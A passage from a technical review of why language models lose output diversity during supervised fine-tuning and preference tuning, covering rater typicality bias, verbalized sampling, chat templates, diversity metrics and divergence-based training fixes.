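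A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one base model on equal numbers of SFT examples, written by two teachers for one copy and ten for the other, and then give both the same preference tuning. The authors list direct tests of data composition as future work.

Other research supports the data explanation for SFT in particular. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* attributes the loss of variety in meaning to the much lower entropy of SFT data compared with pretraining text, and reports that the loss is worse in larger models. Skobelev and colleagues brought models closer to human levels of diversity by training them on human answers, and conclude that SFT has no built-in bias towards collapse. Neither study explains why preference data would reduce a model's diversity further.

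### Raters and familiar text

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that diversity is lost at the preference stage because raters favour typical text even when it is no better. They call this typicality bias. The idea comes from psychology, where experiments have found that people like familiar things and judge easily processed statements to be truer and better.

They measure how typical a text is by its log-probability under a base model, and they write the reward as

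$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

leaving out the post $x$ and a term that is the same for every output. Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the output and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. If $\alpha$ is zero, raters care only about quality.

To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues needed pairs of responses of equal quality. They used HelpSteer, a public set of responses with separate human ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs with the same correctness rating and checked whether the response with the higher log-probability per token also had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. When one response was more typical by one standard deviation, raters found it more helpful about 59% of the time, compared with the 50% expected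 from unbiased raters.

They then looked at four more preference datasets, including the human comparisons of TL;DR summaries. Under five base models, the preferred output was more probable in 54% to 62% of pairs. This check is weaker because it doesn't match the pairs for quality. One of the four datasets, UltraFeedback, contains judgements by GPT-4, so human psychology can't be the whole explanation.

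Even the HelpSteer estimate may include some real quality. One of two equally correct responses can be better organised and more clearly written, and clear writing is both more helpful and easier for a model to predict. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) points out that text sampled to be improbable is often defective. To the extent that raters prefer typical text because it reads better, the resulting loss of diversity is part of the ordinary trade-off between quality and variety, and calling it a bias is misleading.

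The same paper finds that post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for predictable writing when it acts as a judge. This is mildly reassuring for replacing human raters with models, because it is evidence against a loop in which each narrower model serves as the judge for training an even narrower successor.

### How the bias sharpens the distribution

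The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective gives each output a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Substituting the biased reward gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta} = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

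Suppose two summaries are equally good and the SFT model writes one three times as often as the other. An unbiased reward would preserve this ratio, but it becomes 9 to 1 with γ = 2 and 243 to 1 with γ = 5. Among equally good outputs, the bias has the same effect as sampling complete texts at a temperature of 1/γ.

Raters' bias against unusual outputs would explain why a model loses variety among equally good outputs, which the argument about the objective doesn't explain on its own. A perfect reward model wouldn't prevent this loss, because it would reproduce the raters' bias. MARA could cancel the bias among outputs that score above its quality threshold, but a biased reward would push some good, unusual outputs below that threshold.

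The formula doesn't show that the effect is large. Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text, so their estimate of 0.57 has to be divided by the text's length. For summaries of 40 tokens, $\alpha$ would be about 0.014. At β = 0.05, γ is then roughly 1.3, equivalent to lowering the temperature for complete texts from 1 to 0.78. At β = 0.01, γ would be about 2.4. These figures are rough because HelpSteer covers general requests and the reference model in RLHF is normally the SFT model, not the base model. Still, they suggest that typicality bias would have a moderate effect under the penalty Kirk and colleagues used and a much stronger one under a weak penalty.

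Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias a fundamental cause of mode collapse, but they didn't train a model on preference data with the bias removed. In their own results for the Tulu models, diversity on poems fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, so about 70% of the drop came before any preference tuning. Typicality bias also can't easily explain why the smallest OPT models in Kirk's experiment lost most of their diversity, since their reward models were too inaccurate to have learned the raters' taste.

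### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues also propose a prompting method, verbalized sampling, that recovers some of the lost variety without any training. The user asks for several responses at once, such as five jokes about coffee, each with its probability. The user can also ask for only responses with a probability below 10%, and lowering this limit makes the responses more varied.

The reasoning is that a narrowed model gives the most typical reply to any request. A request for one joke therefore gets the most typical joke, while a request for a set of jokes with probabilities gets a typical set, which may reflect the range of jokes in the pretraining data. When asked for US states in this way, Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities close to the frequencies of state names in a large pretraining corpus, with a KL divergence of 0.12. The paper's proof is weaker than this example, because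 it shows only that a list with probabilities can represent the base model's distribution, not that a tuned model will give the right distribution.

For poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the embedding diversity of ordinary requests. A model asked five times for a joke about cars told the same one about a fork in the road every time, but produced five different jokes with verbalized sampling. Human raters also noticed the difference. The table shows their ratings of pairs of outputs, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

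| Task | One response per request | Several per request | Several with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for several at once. The probabilities made more difference for poems and stories.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) casts more doubt on the role of the probabilities. It compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers, using questions with many valid answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 50 answers, the plain request covered 90% of the valid ones and verbalized sampling covered 84%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the two methods covered about the same share.

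The basic verbalized sampling prompt lowered the quality of creative writing somewhat, though less in larger models. Versions that added a reasoning step or spread the request over several turns raised quality in the larger models. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. In another test, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 1,000 mathematics problems each, and smaller models were trained on them. Their average accuracy on three benchmarks was 30.6% with problems requested one at a time, 34.3% with plain lists and 36.1% with basic verbalized sampling. None of the reported tests involved summarisation.

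For the Tulu model after DPO, verbalized sampling kept about two thirds of the base model's diversity on poems, while ordinary requests kept less than a quarter. Much of the variety was evidently still available in the tuned weights. This conflicts with the claim by Karouzos and colleagues that changes at the time of use alone cannot fix the loss, but the only such change they tried was removing the reasoning. The result provides little evidence for or against typicality bias, however, because the prompt could work equally well if SFT data or the training objective had made the model's default reply too narrow.

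### Chat templates

Developers usually format each training example with a chat template, a fixed set of markers that separates the user's message from the model's reply, and use the same template when people talk to the finished model. Yun, An and colleagues (2025) suspected in *The Price of Format* that models learn to associate the template with a narrow way of answering.

They first compared five instruction-tuned models with and without their templates on nine tasks, including story completion, everyday questions and requests for a random news item. Removing the template increased diversity in 41 of the 45 comparisons. On one story-completion task, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's embedding diversity rose from 0.20 to 0.38. Replacing the special markers with meaningless ones increased diversity only a little, and even plain labels for the two speakers reduced it. Raising the temperature added less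 variety with the template than without it. Asking the model for diverse answers also increased diversity on some tasks, but usually by less than removing the template did.

These comparisons show that the template triggers narrower behaviour, but removing it also takes the model outside the format it was trained on. Yun and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on the same SFT examples with and without a template. The table gives embedding diversity for two story tasks and accuracy on two tests of quality.

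| Template used | Story Cloze | WritingPrompts | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In training and afterwards | 0.38 | 0.42 | 39% | 31% |
| In training only | 0.46 | 0.55 | 24% | 16% |
| Never | 0.39 | 0.53 | 44% | 31% |

Dropping the template only after training gave the most varied stories but greatly reduced accuracy. The model trained and tested without a template kept its accuracy on both tests. It gained almost as much diversity on WritingPrompts but hardly any on Story Cloze, so part of the effect in the first comparison probably came from the unfamiliar format. Its answers to general questions also received higher scores from a reward model than those of the model with the template, but it did worse on HumanEval (13% against 16%).

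This experiment changed the format of the data while keeping the examples and the training method the same. It therefore isolates one property of the data more cleanly than the Olmo comparison does. It used only SFT, so it doesn't show whether preference tuning without a template would also preserve more diversity.

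## The view that little of value is lost

Automatic diversity measures also count differences nobody wants, such as mistakes and unneeded paraphrases. If tuning mainly removes these differences, it can sharply lower a model's diversity scores while users lose almost nothing. Some researchers also argue that tuned models combine the useful variety into single, longer answers, or that tasks such as summarisation need little variety.

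### Diversity among good outputs

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, propose counting only outputs that are good enough to use. For $K$ outputs to one prompt, let $V(y)$ be 1 if output $y$ is valid and 0 if it isn't, and let $S(y)$ stand for its meaning. Effective semantic diversity is the number of different meanings among the valid outputs, divided by the number of all outputs:

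$$\mathrm{Div} = \frac{\big|\{S(y_k) : V(y_k) = 1\}\big|}{K}$$

Suppose a model writes ten summaries of a post before tuning and ten after. Before tuning, four are acceptable, two of which say the same thing, and the six bad ones all differ. After tuning, nine are acceptable, five of which say the same thing, and one is bad.

| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Different summaries, good or bad | 9 | 6 |
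| Acceptable summaries | 4 | 9 |
| Different acceptable summaries | 3 | 5 |
| Pairs of acceptable summaries that differ | 83% | 72% |

Effective semantic diversity rises from 0.3 to 0.5 after tuning, entirely because more of the summaries are acceptable. The model writes fewer different summaries overall, and its acceptable ones repeat more often. A user who throws away bad summaries and stops after four acceptable ones would need roughly half as many attempts after tuning, but would end up with about 2.8 different summaries on average instead of three.

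Shypula and colleagues tested the idea mainly on programs, because software can check both validity and meaning. They took 108 competitive programming problems and removed the goal, leaving a description of the input, an example and an empty function. In one task, the model receives lists of four numbers and decides what to compute from them. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input, and two programs counted as having the same meaning if they returned the same outputs on all the tests. The models were base, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, both small (7 or 8 billion parameters) and large (70 billion).

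They also had the models write stories from 100 prompts. GPT-4.1-mini rated the quality of each story and the similarity of pairs of stories.

The table shows how preference-tuned models differed from SFT models. Each figure is an effect size, the difference between the two averages in standard deviations. Researchers usually call 0.8 or more a large effect. The row for diversity regardless of quality uses embeddings for programs and GPT-4.1-mini's similarity ratings for stories.

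| Measure | All programs | Valid programs only | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity or quality | +0.97 | – | +2.36 |
| Effective semantic diversity | +0.77 | −1.31 | +1.54 |
| Diversity regardless of quality | −1.86 | −1.39 | −2.39 |
| Varied wording (EAD) | −0.83 | −0.05 | +1.48 |

On all programs, the usual measures showed a loss of diversity and the new measure showed a gain. The gain was large for reinforcement learning (2.49) but small and statistically unclear for DPO (0.39).

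The second column is the best evidence against the claim that nothing of value is lost. Among valid programs, the preference-tuned models varied their wording about as much as the SFT models did, but their programs more often did the same thing. Removing broken programs can therefore explain the loss of varied wording but not the loss of varied function. Shypula and colleagues acknowledge this, and conclude that the extra valid programs more than made up for the repetition.

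Some of the measured gain may come from how they scored pairs. The simple count depends on the number of outputs in the set, so they used a version that compares two outputs at a time. It counts a pair as different whenever exactly one of the two programs is valid. Suppose a model's valid programs all do the same thing. If 30% of its programs are valid, 42% of pairs count as different. If 50% are valid, 50% of pairs do, although the model still writes only one kind of working program. The comparison restricted to valid programs doesn't have this problem.

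The story scores have no threshold. A pair's score is the quality of the first story times the quality of the second times their dissimilarity. Two stories with a quality of 0.6 each and a dissimilarity of 0.5 score 0.18, while two with a quality of 0.9 each and a dissimilarity of 0.3 score 0.24. The second pair scores higher even though its stories are much more alike, so the result depends on how heavily the formula weights quality. The threshold for programs is very low, since a function can run without errors and still do nothing useful.

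Nobody has applied this measure to summaries. Karouzos and colleagues found that the balance between removed errors and genuine narrowing in Olmo 3 varied greatly from task to task, so results for programs are a poor guide to summaries. In at least one case, better quality is unlikely to have made up for the lost diversity. The largest OPT model that Kirk and colleagues tuned with RLHF wrote nearly the same summary of a post sixteen times. The SFT model would have more effective diversity if just two of its sixteen summaries were acceptable and different from each other, however good the RLHF model's summary was.

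### Several answers merged into one

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that much of the variety missing across a tuned model's answers is still present within each answer. If a base model answers a disputed question five times, three answers may be yes and two no. A tuned model's five answers may all explain both sides. They are then nearly identical, but a user who reads only one learns more than from a single base-model answer. The paper uses terms from earlier work to describe this as a move from distributional pluralism, where different views appear in different answers, to Overton pluralism, where one answer covers the range of reasonable views.

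The study compared the Llama 2 base model with Llama 2 Chat, both with 7 billion parameters. One set of 434 questions covered controversies, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark. Another set of 50 open-ended questions asked for advice or opinions, such as who the greatest woman in history is. Each model answered every question five times at temperature 0.5.

The chat model's answers were more alike, much longer and, according to GPT-4, much more helpful. On the controversies, the overlap in vocabulary between answers to the same question rose from 0.17 to 0.36, and the answers became about eleven times as long. On the open-ended questions, the overlap rose from 0.11 to 0.34 and the answers became nearly four times as long.

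Lake and colleagues tested whether tuning had removed anything useful by comparing the base model's answers to the open-ended questions with the chat model's. GPT-4 rated how much of each base answer the chat answer already covered and, separately, how helpful the base answer was. The base answers with the most new information were mostly unhelpful, and the helpful ones mostly repeated information in the chat answer.

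For the controversies, GPT-4 sorted the answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most of the base model's answers took one side. The chat model presented both sides much more often, and its five answers to a question were much more likely to take the same stance.

These tests support merging on questions where a long answer is welcome, but GPT-4 may have rated a short answer defending an unusual view as unhelpful because it left out everything else. For some of these questions, a plain "no" is also better than presenting both sides. Length can't fully explain why tuned answers are alike, either. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to the controversies were less than a quarter as long as Llama 2 Chat's but overlapped even more (0.45), and the study doesn't report whether they covered both sides.

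Lake and colleagues also tested whether tuning had added anything. They gave the base model worked examples and a short summary of the chat model's answer. The closest of the base model's five answers was about as similar to the chat answer as two chat answers were to each other. They conclude that tuning selects the useful part of what the base model could already write, without extending it. However, the summary already contained much of the content, so the base model did not have to come up with it by itself.

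Merging requires space, which a short summary of a Reddit post doesn't have. Suppose a post makes eight points and a summary has room for three. A model that always picks the same three leaves out the other five however often the user asks. If a model picks three at random each time, five summaries will cover about seven of the eight on average. The random model isn't necessarily better, since the fixed three may be the ones that matter most. But neither model can fit all eight points into one summary, so a single summary can't make up for the variety lost between summaries.

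A longer summary has more room to combine points that would otherwise be spread across several summaries. This may partly explain why the student models that Karouzos, Tan and Aletras trained on a stronger model's long summaries varied so little in their output. A direct test would be to list the points made in sixteen SFT summaries of an article and count how many appear in one tuned summary of the same length. Lake and colleagues excluded summarisation requests, partly because they considered the solutions to such tasks narrow.

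### Whether summaries need to vary

Kirk and colleagues did not think the loss of diversity they measured would harm summarisation much. In a note on the wider impact of their work, they wrote that a chatbot should be able to produce diverse outputs but that this is "less important" for a summarisation system. A second summary that differs in substance may only leave a reader unsure which to trust.

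Differences between summaries can also be a sign of mistakes. *Improving abstractive summarization with energy-based re-ranking* (2022) shows that forcing summaries to differ can make them less accurate. The experiment generated several candidate summaries of each CNN/DailyMail article and kept the one that scored highest on a chosen measure. When the generation method penalised candidates for resembling one another, the summaries it kept were less consistent with the article, with consistency scores of 91% to 94%, compared with 95% to 96% without the penalty. This is evidence about forced variety, which may push a model towards wording it would otherwise avoid, not about the variety an SFT model shows by itself.

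*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* develops the idea that the need for variety depends on the task. It sorts requests into eight categories and defines what counts as a meaningful difference in each. If a question has one right answer, no difference is useful. Solutions to a mathematics problem should differ only in method, stories in elements such as plot and tone, and advice in point of view.

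In a small study, 22 people judged whether pairs of responses were meaningfully different. Half received the definition for the relevant category, and half relied on their own sense of what mattered. The two groups' majority judgements had a correlation of 0.90. Language models that used the definitions had correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with the judgements of the group without definitions, compared with 0.78 for embedding diversity and 0.63 for vocabulary overlap. People therefore seem to apply different standards to different tasks without being told to.

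The paper also questions whether quality and diversity conflict as much as other studies suggest. It sampled five responses per prompt from each of five models, sometimes by raising the temperature and sometimes by asking for different responses. GPT-4o's responses showed a large tradeoff when diversity was measured by vocabulary and quality by a reward model. The tradeoff almost disappeared when diversity was measured using category-specific definitions and quality using a checklist of requirements written for each prompt.

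The checklist scores run from 1 to 5, and the relevant differences lay between 4 ("good") and 5 ("very good"). A scale this coarse may miss losses that a reward model detects, although a reward model may also give low scores to good but unusual responses. The comparison also concerns ways of prompting models that developers had already tuned, so it provides little evidence of what tuning removed. In preliminary experiments with DPO and GRPO, the researchers found that meaningful variety did not always collapse during tuning.

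Summarisation has no category of its own in this scheme, so the paper groups it with other writing tasks. It links these to three categories: questions with many correct answers, creative writing, and advice or opinions. It doesn't link summarisation to questions with a single correct answer, the only category in which no variety is useful. This is consistent with the fact that two accurate summaries can emphasise different parts of a text. A suitable definition of variety for summaries might ignore wording, treat contradictions as errors and count a difference only when one summary includes an important point that the other omits. None of the measures in Kirk's experiment works this way, so their scores can't show how much of this variety the RLHF model lost.

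### Choosing among several summaries

Even if a reader wants only one summary, the system may generate several and return the best, a method called best-of-N. This gains nothing when all the candidates are the same. If the candidates' scores follow a bell curve, the best of sixteen is on average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. A model with a mean score of 60 and a standard deviation of 10 would then return summaries that average about 78. A tuned model with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 2 would average only about 74, even though it does better when each model generates a single summary.

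Choosing summaries by score helps only when they differ in quality. If sixteen summaries cover different points equally well, choosing by score gains nothing, although a reader could still choose among them by taste.

Kirk and colleagues recommended considering SFT over RLHF for systems that generate many outputs and keep the best. Their summarisation results support this, since the best of 16 summaries from the SFT model beat single summaries from the RLHF model. They did not report best-of-16 results for the RLHF model, which would have shown how much selection can improve summaries after RLHF.

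An older experiment compares sets of candidate summaries with different amounts of variety. *Unsupervised Summarization Re-ranking* (2022) used PEGASUS, a summarisation model from before preference tuning became common, to generate 20 summaries of each CNN/DailyMail article. A second program then picked one without seeing the human-written summary. The experiment compared three ways of generating the candidates. Beam search keeps several high-probability texts as it writes, often ending up with near-copies. The others were diverse beam search, which adds a penalty for similarity, and top-p sampling. The scores are averages of ROUGE, which measures how much the wording overlaps with the human-written summary.

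| How PEGASUS wrote the candidates | Before re-ranking | After re-ranking | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 26.99 | 28.38 | 1.39 |
| Diverse beam search | 26.01 | 27.87 | 1.86 |
| Top-p sampling | 24.03 | 27.11 | 3.08 |

Selection raised the scores of random samples more than twice as much as those of beam search candidates, but the samples scored so much lower beforehand that they still ranked last. Pooling all 60 candidates gave the highest score, 28.59, which was only 0.21 more than beam search alone. Variety increases the gain from selection but doesn't guarantee a better final summary.

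The energy-based re-ranking experiment also had mixed results. It used an ideal selector, which always found the candidate with the best score on the chosen measure. The similarity penalty raised the best score from 47 to nearly 51 on ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, but lowered it from 66 to about 65 on relevance. Whether more varied candidates contain a better summary therefore depends on the measure used.

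Stronger models may also gain less from diversity. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) varied the prompts for HumanEval programming problems and measured the chance that at least one of 100 attempts was correct. The best method raised this chance from 90.9% to 96.3% for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, but only from 96.3% to 98.2% for one with 72 billion. The larger model had few failures left to fix, which is partly a limit of the benchmark.

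Systems can also use agreement among candidates to detect mistakes. Minimum Bayes risk decoding picks the candidate that agrees best with all the others:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \sum_{y'} u(y, y')$$

Here $u(y, y')$ scores how well two candidates agree. If twelve of sixteen summaries say that a meeting took place on Tuesday and four say Thursday, the method tends to pick one that says Tuesday. *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization Using Minimum Bayes Risk* (2026) applies this method to summaries, including sets of sixteen from Llama 3, and measures agreement with a score based on entailment.

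Checking a summary by generating several and comparing them relies on mistakes varying more than correct statements do. If a narrowly tuned model gives the same wrong day in all sixteen summaries, the comparison misses the mistake. Consistency is evidence of accuracy only when the model could easily have written something else. A tuned model may still be more accurate on average, but users can learn less about its reliability by asking it again.

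### Opinions and minority views

The case for variety is strongest when the source material contains disagreement. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2024) examined whether models reflect the range of opinion in what people write. It defines generative monoculture as a model's outputs varying less than human-written texts for the same task in some chosen property, such as sentiment or topic.

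They took ten reader reviews of each of 742 books from Goodreads and had models write ten reviews of each book. A classifier labelled each review positive or negative. The table shows the share of books whose reviews were almost entirely positive, averaging above 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Reviews written by | Books with almost entirely positive reviews |
|---|---|
| People | 2.8% |
| Llama 2 13B, base | 5.9% |
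| Vicuna 13B (SFT) | 44.7% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat (RLHF) | 82.1% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 100% |

The base model came close to the human range, but the tuned models lost most of that range. Wu and colleagues conclude that RLHF does the most damage, but the comparison can't isolate its effect, because Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat were trained on different data and Llama 2 Chat also went through SFT. Still, the gap between the base model and Vicuna suggests that SFT alone can make reviews much more positive.

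Simple remedies helped only partly. Asking Llama 2 Chat to write as a particular person lowered its share from 82.1% to 58.1%. Raising the temperature to 1.5 without cutting off unlikely tokens left only about half its reviews readable. The removal of bad outputs does not easily explain these results, since a negative review can be as well written and informative as a positive one.

The same study found a case where narrowing mostly helped. On 100 easy programming problems, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet wrote correct solutions more than twice as often as people did, and the models' programs generally used less time and memory. Their correct solutions also used a smaller range of algorithms. Wu and colleagues regard the extra efficiency as a benefit, but warn that if many companies use nearly the same code, they may share the same security flaws.

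Writing a review from a title is a different task from summarising reviews that the model can read. A summary of ten reviews can report in one sentence that most readers loved a book and two found it slow, so a single summary could include both opinions. But a model tuned towards positive text may leave the complaint out. None of these studies tested this. A simple test would be to give a model sets of reviews with a known share of complaints and count how often its summaries mention them.

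Whether such an omission matters depends partly on how many people read summaries from the same model. Suppose an SFT model mentions a minority complaint in three of every ten summaries. Someone who reads one summary will probably miss the complaint, but if a thousand readers each request their own, about 300 will see it. If tuning makes the model give the same summary every time, either all thousand readers see the complaint or none do. The argument that people need only one good summary is about individual readers, so it doesn't account for this effect.

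*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) similarly argues that when people disagree about values, uniform outputs inevitably favour one part of the range. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) cites research suggesting that language models make their users' own writing more alike and that models lose more diversity when they train on synthetic text. Together, these effects could form a feedback loop that reduces diversity further over time. One step of this loop has already appeared in summarisation, where the student model picked up its teacher's "The article discusses" template.

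## Training methods meant to keep both quality and diversity

If current training methods cause part of the tradeoff, a better method should raise diversity without lowering quality. Many papers report doing this, but showing that a new model is more diverse than a baseline isn't enough, because raising the baseline's temperature would also make it more diverse. For example, a baseline might have a quality of 60 and a diversity of 0.30 at temperature 1, and 55 and 0.38 at a higher temperature. A new method that scores 56 and 0.37 offers about the same tradeoff as raising the baseline's temperature, while one that scores 60 and 0.37 improves on it.

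Training that rewards a particular diversity score will probably raise that score, even if readers see little more variety.

### Penalising the model for dropping outputs

The usual penalty, called reverse KL in this research, averages over outputs that the tuned model writes. Forward KL averages over the reference model's outputs instead:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

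Suppose the SFT model writes two kinds of summary equally often, and tuning makes the second kind rare. Reverse KL never exceeds 0.69, however rare the second kind becomes. Forward KL is 1.6 when the second kind has a probability of 1% and 6.2 when its probability is one in a million, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence and α-divergences lie between the two.

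Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, built these penalties into DPO. Writing $u$ for an output's probability under the tuned model divided by its probability under the reference model, their loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta f'(u_w) - \beta f'(u_l)\big)$$

where $f'(u)$ is $\log u + 1$ for reverse KL, which gives ordinary DPO, and $-1/u$ for forward KL. Suppose annotators choose one summary over another 73% of the time, β is 0.1, and the chosen summary keeps its original probability. With reverse KL, the loss is lowest when the rejected summary has become 22,000 times less likely than before. With forward KL, a factor of 11 is enough.

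The losses were tested on Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with the HH dialogue preferences and 25 sampled responses per prompt. Accuracy is apparently the share of test pairs on which the trained model favours the response people chose. If so, it measures how well the model learned the preferences, not the quality of its own responses.

| Divergence | Accuracy (%) | Entropy | Distinct 2-grams |
|---|---|---|---|
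| Reverse KL | 67.2 | 12.25 | 0.151 |
| JS | 66.8 | 12.31 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.8 | 12.85 | 0.199 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.7 | 12.90 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.4 | 12.98 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.3 | 13.01 | 0.210 |

Forward KL gave the most varied responses, but its accuracy was only slightly better than chance. No alternative beat reverse KL on both accuracy and diversity, and Wang and colleagues reasonably present the choice of divergence as a way to balance the two.

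### Whether the divergence is the cause

GX-Chen and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues argue that changing the divergence doesn't remove the cause of the collapse. The exact solution under forward KL shows what does and doesn't change. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives it for a model choosing among strategies, and the same formula applies to outputs:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\lambda - r(y)}$$

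where $\lambda$ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. An output's probability now falls in proportion to $1/(\lambda - r)$, not exponentially. For two outputs that the reference model writes equally often, the weaker one would have these probabilities:

| β | Reward gap | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 12% | 19% |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.0000002% | 2.4% |
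| 0.001 | 0.1 | effectively 0 | 0.5% |

Forward KL therefore preserves weaker outputs much better than reverse KL, but it doesn't prevent concentration. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* proves that the best strategy still gets nearly all the probability if the reward gap is large enough relative to β. In the two-output example, reducing the weaker output's probability to 1% requires a gap of about 50 times β under forward KL, compared with 4.6 times β under reverse KL.

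When rewards are equal, the choice makes no difference, because both solutions keep the reference model's ratio. Sinha and colleagues add that a KL penalty merely opposes the pressure from maximising average reward, and developers have to tune it carefully to prevent collapse. After their correction to the reward, the penalty only has to control how close the model stays to the reference.

The most favourable results for forward KL come from a different kind of training, in which rewards come from checking answers. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained models this way on mathematics and SQL database queries. They call the divergence a "neglected key" to mitigating diversity collapse. Before training, the model attempts each problem eight times. Problems it nearly always solves are trained without the reward, using only a forward KL or JS penalty on correct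 answers saved from the original model. The other problems are trained with the reward and no penalty. Forward KL on saved answers is the ordinary SFT loss plus a constant, so it in effect fine-tunes the model on its old solutions.

The table shows accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training on SQL. Bird is the dataset closest to the training problems, and Spider is a second SQL dataset.

| Model | Bird, 1 attempt | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, 1 attempt | Spider, 16 attempts |
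|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| JS | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 |

The forward KL and JS versions beat GRPO in every column, so they improved the trade-off between quality and diversity on this task, although neither fully recovered the original model's 16-attempt scores. The results are weaker evidence about the effect of the divergence itself. On Bird, forward and reverse KL were practically tied. Forward KL's advantage appeared on less familiar problems, including mathematics, where the SQL-trained model averaged 61.0 over several attempts with forward KL and 48.5 with reverse KL, against 60.4 before training. Some of this advantage may come from the new method's splitting of problems into two groups, which the reverse KL baseline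 lacks.

When Li, Zhou and colleagues applied both the reward and the JS penalty to all the problems, the 16-attempt score on Bird rose to 76.6, above the original model's, but single-attempt accuracy fell to 57.4, below GRPO's, so this version only traded one for the other. Their method normally restrains the model only on problems with little left to learn, which probably explains why it avoided the loss of accuracy that Wang and colleagues found. DPO with forward KL restrains the model on the same pairs it is learning from.

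Two other sources appear to disagree with them. One, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on mathematics and found that reverse KL worked better. It suggests that forward KL kept entropy higher than is useful for mathematical reasoning. The conflict is real, since the task is the same, but the penalty in this paper also helps decide which tokens get credit, and it applies to unsolved problems as well as solved ones.

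The other disagreement is mostly only apparent, because the examples used for training come from different sources. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, argues that reinforcement learning with reverse KL preserves a model's existing knowledge better than SFT, which minimises forward KL. Minimising forward KL makes a model cover whatever distribution supplies the examples. In ordinary SFT that is new data, and covering it can take probability away from what the model already knew. Li, Zhou and colleagues instead took the examples from the model's own earlier answers.

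### Choosing rare outputs as the preferred ones

Diverse preference optimisation (DivPO) keeps the DPO loss and changes the pairs. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, have the model write a pool of responses to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. Responses whose scores lie within a fraction ρ of the pool's score range from the top form the set $Y_c$, and those equally close to the bottom form $Y_r$. If scores run from 2 to 12 and ρ is 30%, $Y_c$ contains the responses that score at least 9 and $Y_r$ those that score at most 5. The training pair is then

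$$y_c = \arg\max_{y \in Y_c} D(y, Y_c), \qquad y_r = \arg\min_{y \in Y_r} D(y, Y_r)$$

$D$ measures how unusual a response is, using its negative log-probability, the rarity of its words, or a score from another language model. Training therefore raises the probability of good, unusual responses and lowers that of bad, common ones. When ρ is zero, the pairs are the best and worst responses, as in ordinary DPO.

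In the first test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct invented people with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. When the model kept generating new pairs during training, only 8.5% of the attributes were unique after DPO, compared with 54.1% after DivPO based on word rarity. Both methods scored about 0.14 on a separate reward model and produced correctly formatted answers over 99% of the time. The 45.6% gain reported in the abstract is the difference in percentage points, and the share of unique attributes was more than six times as high with DivPO.

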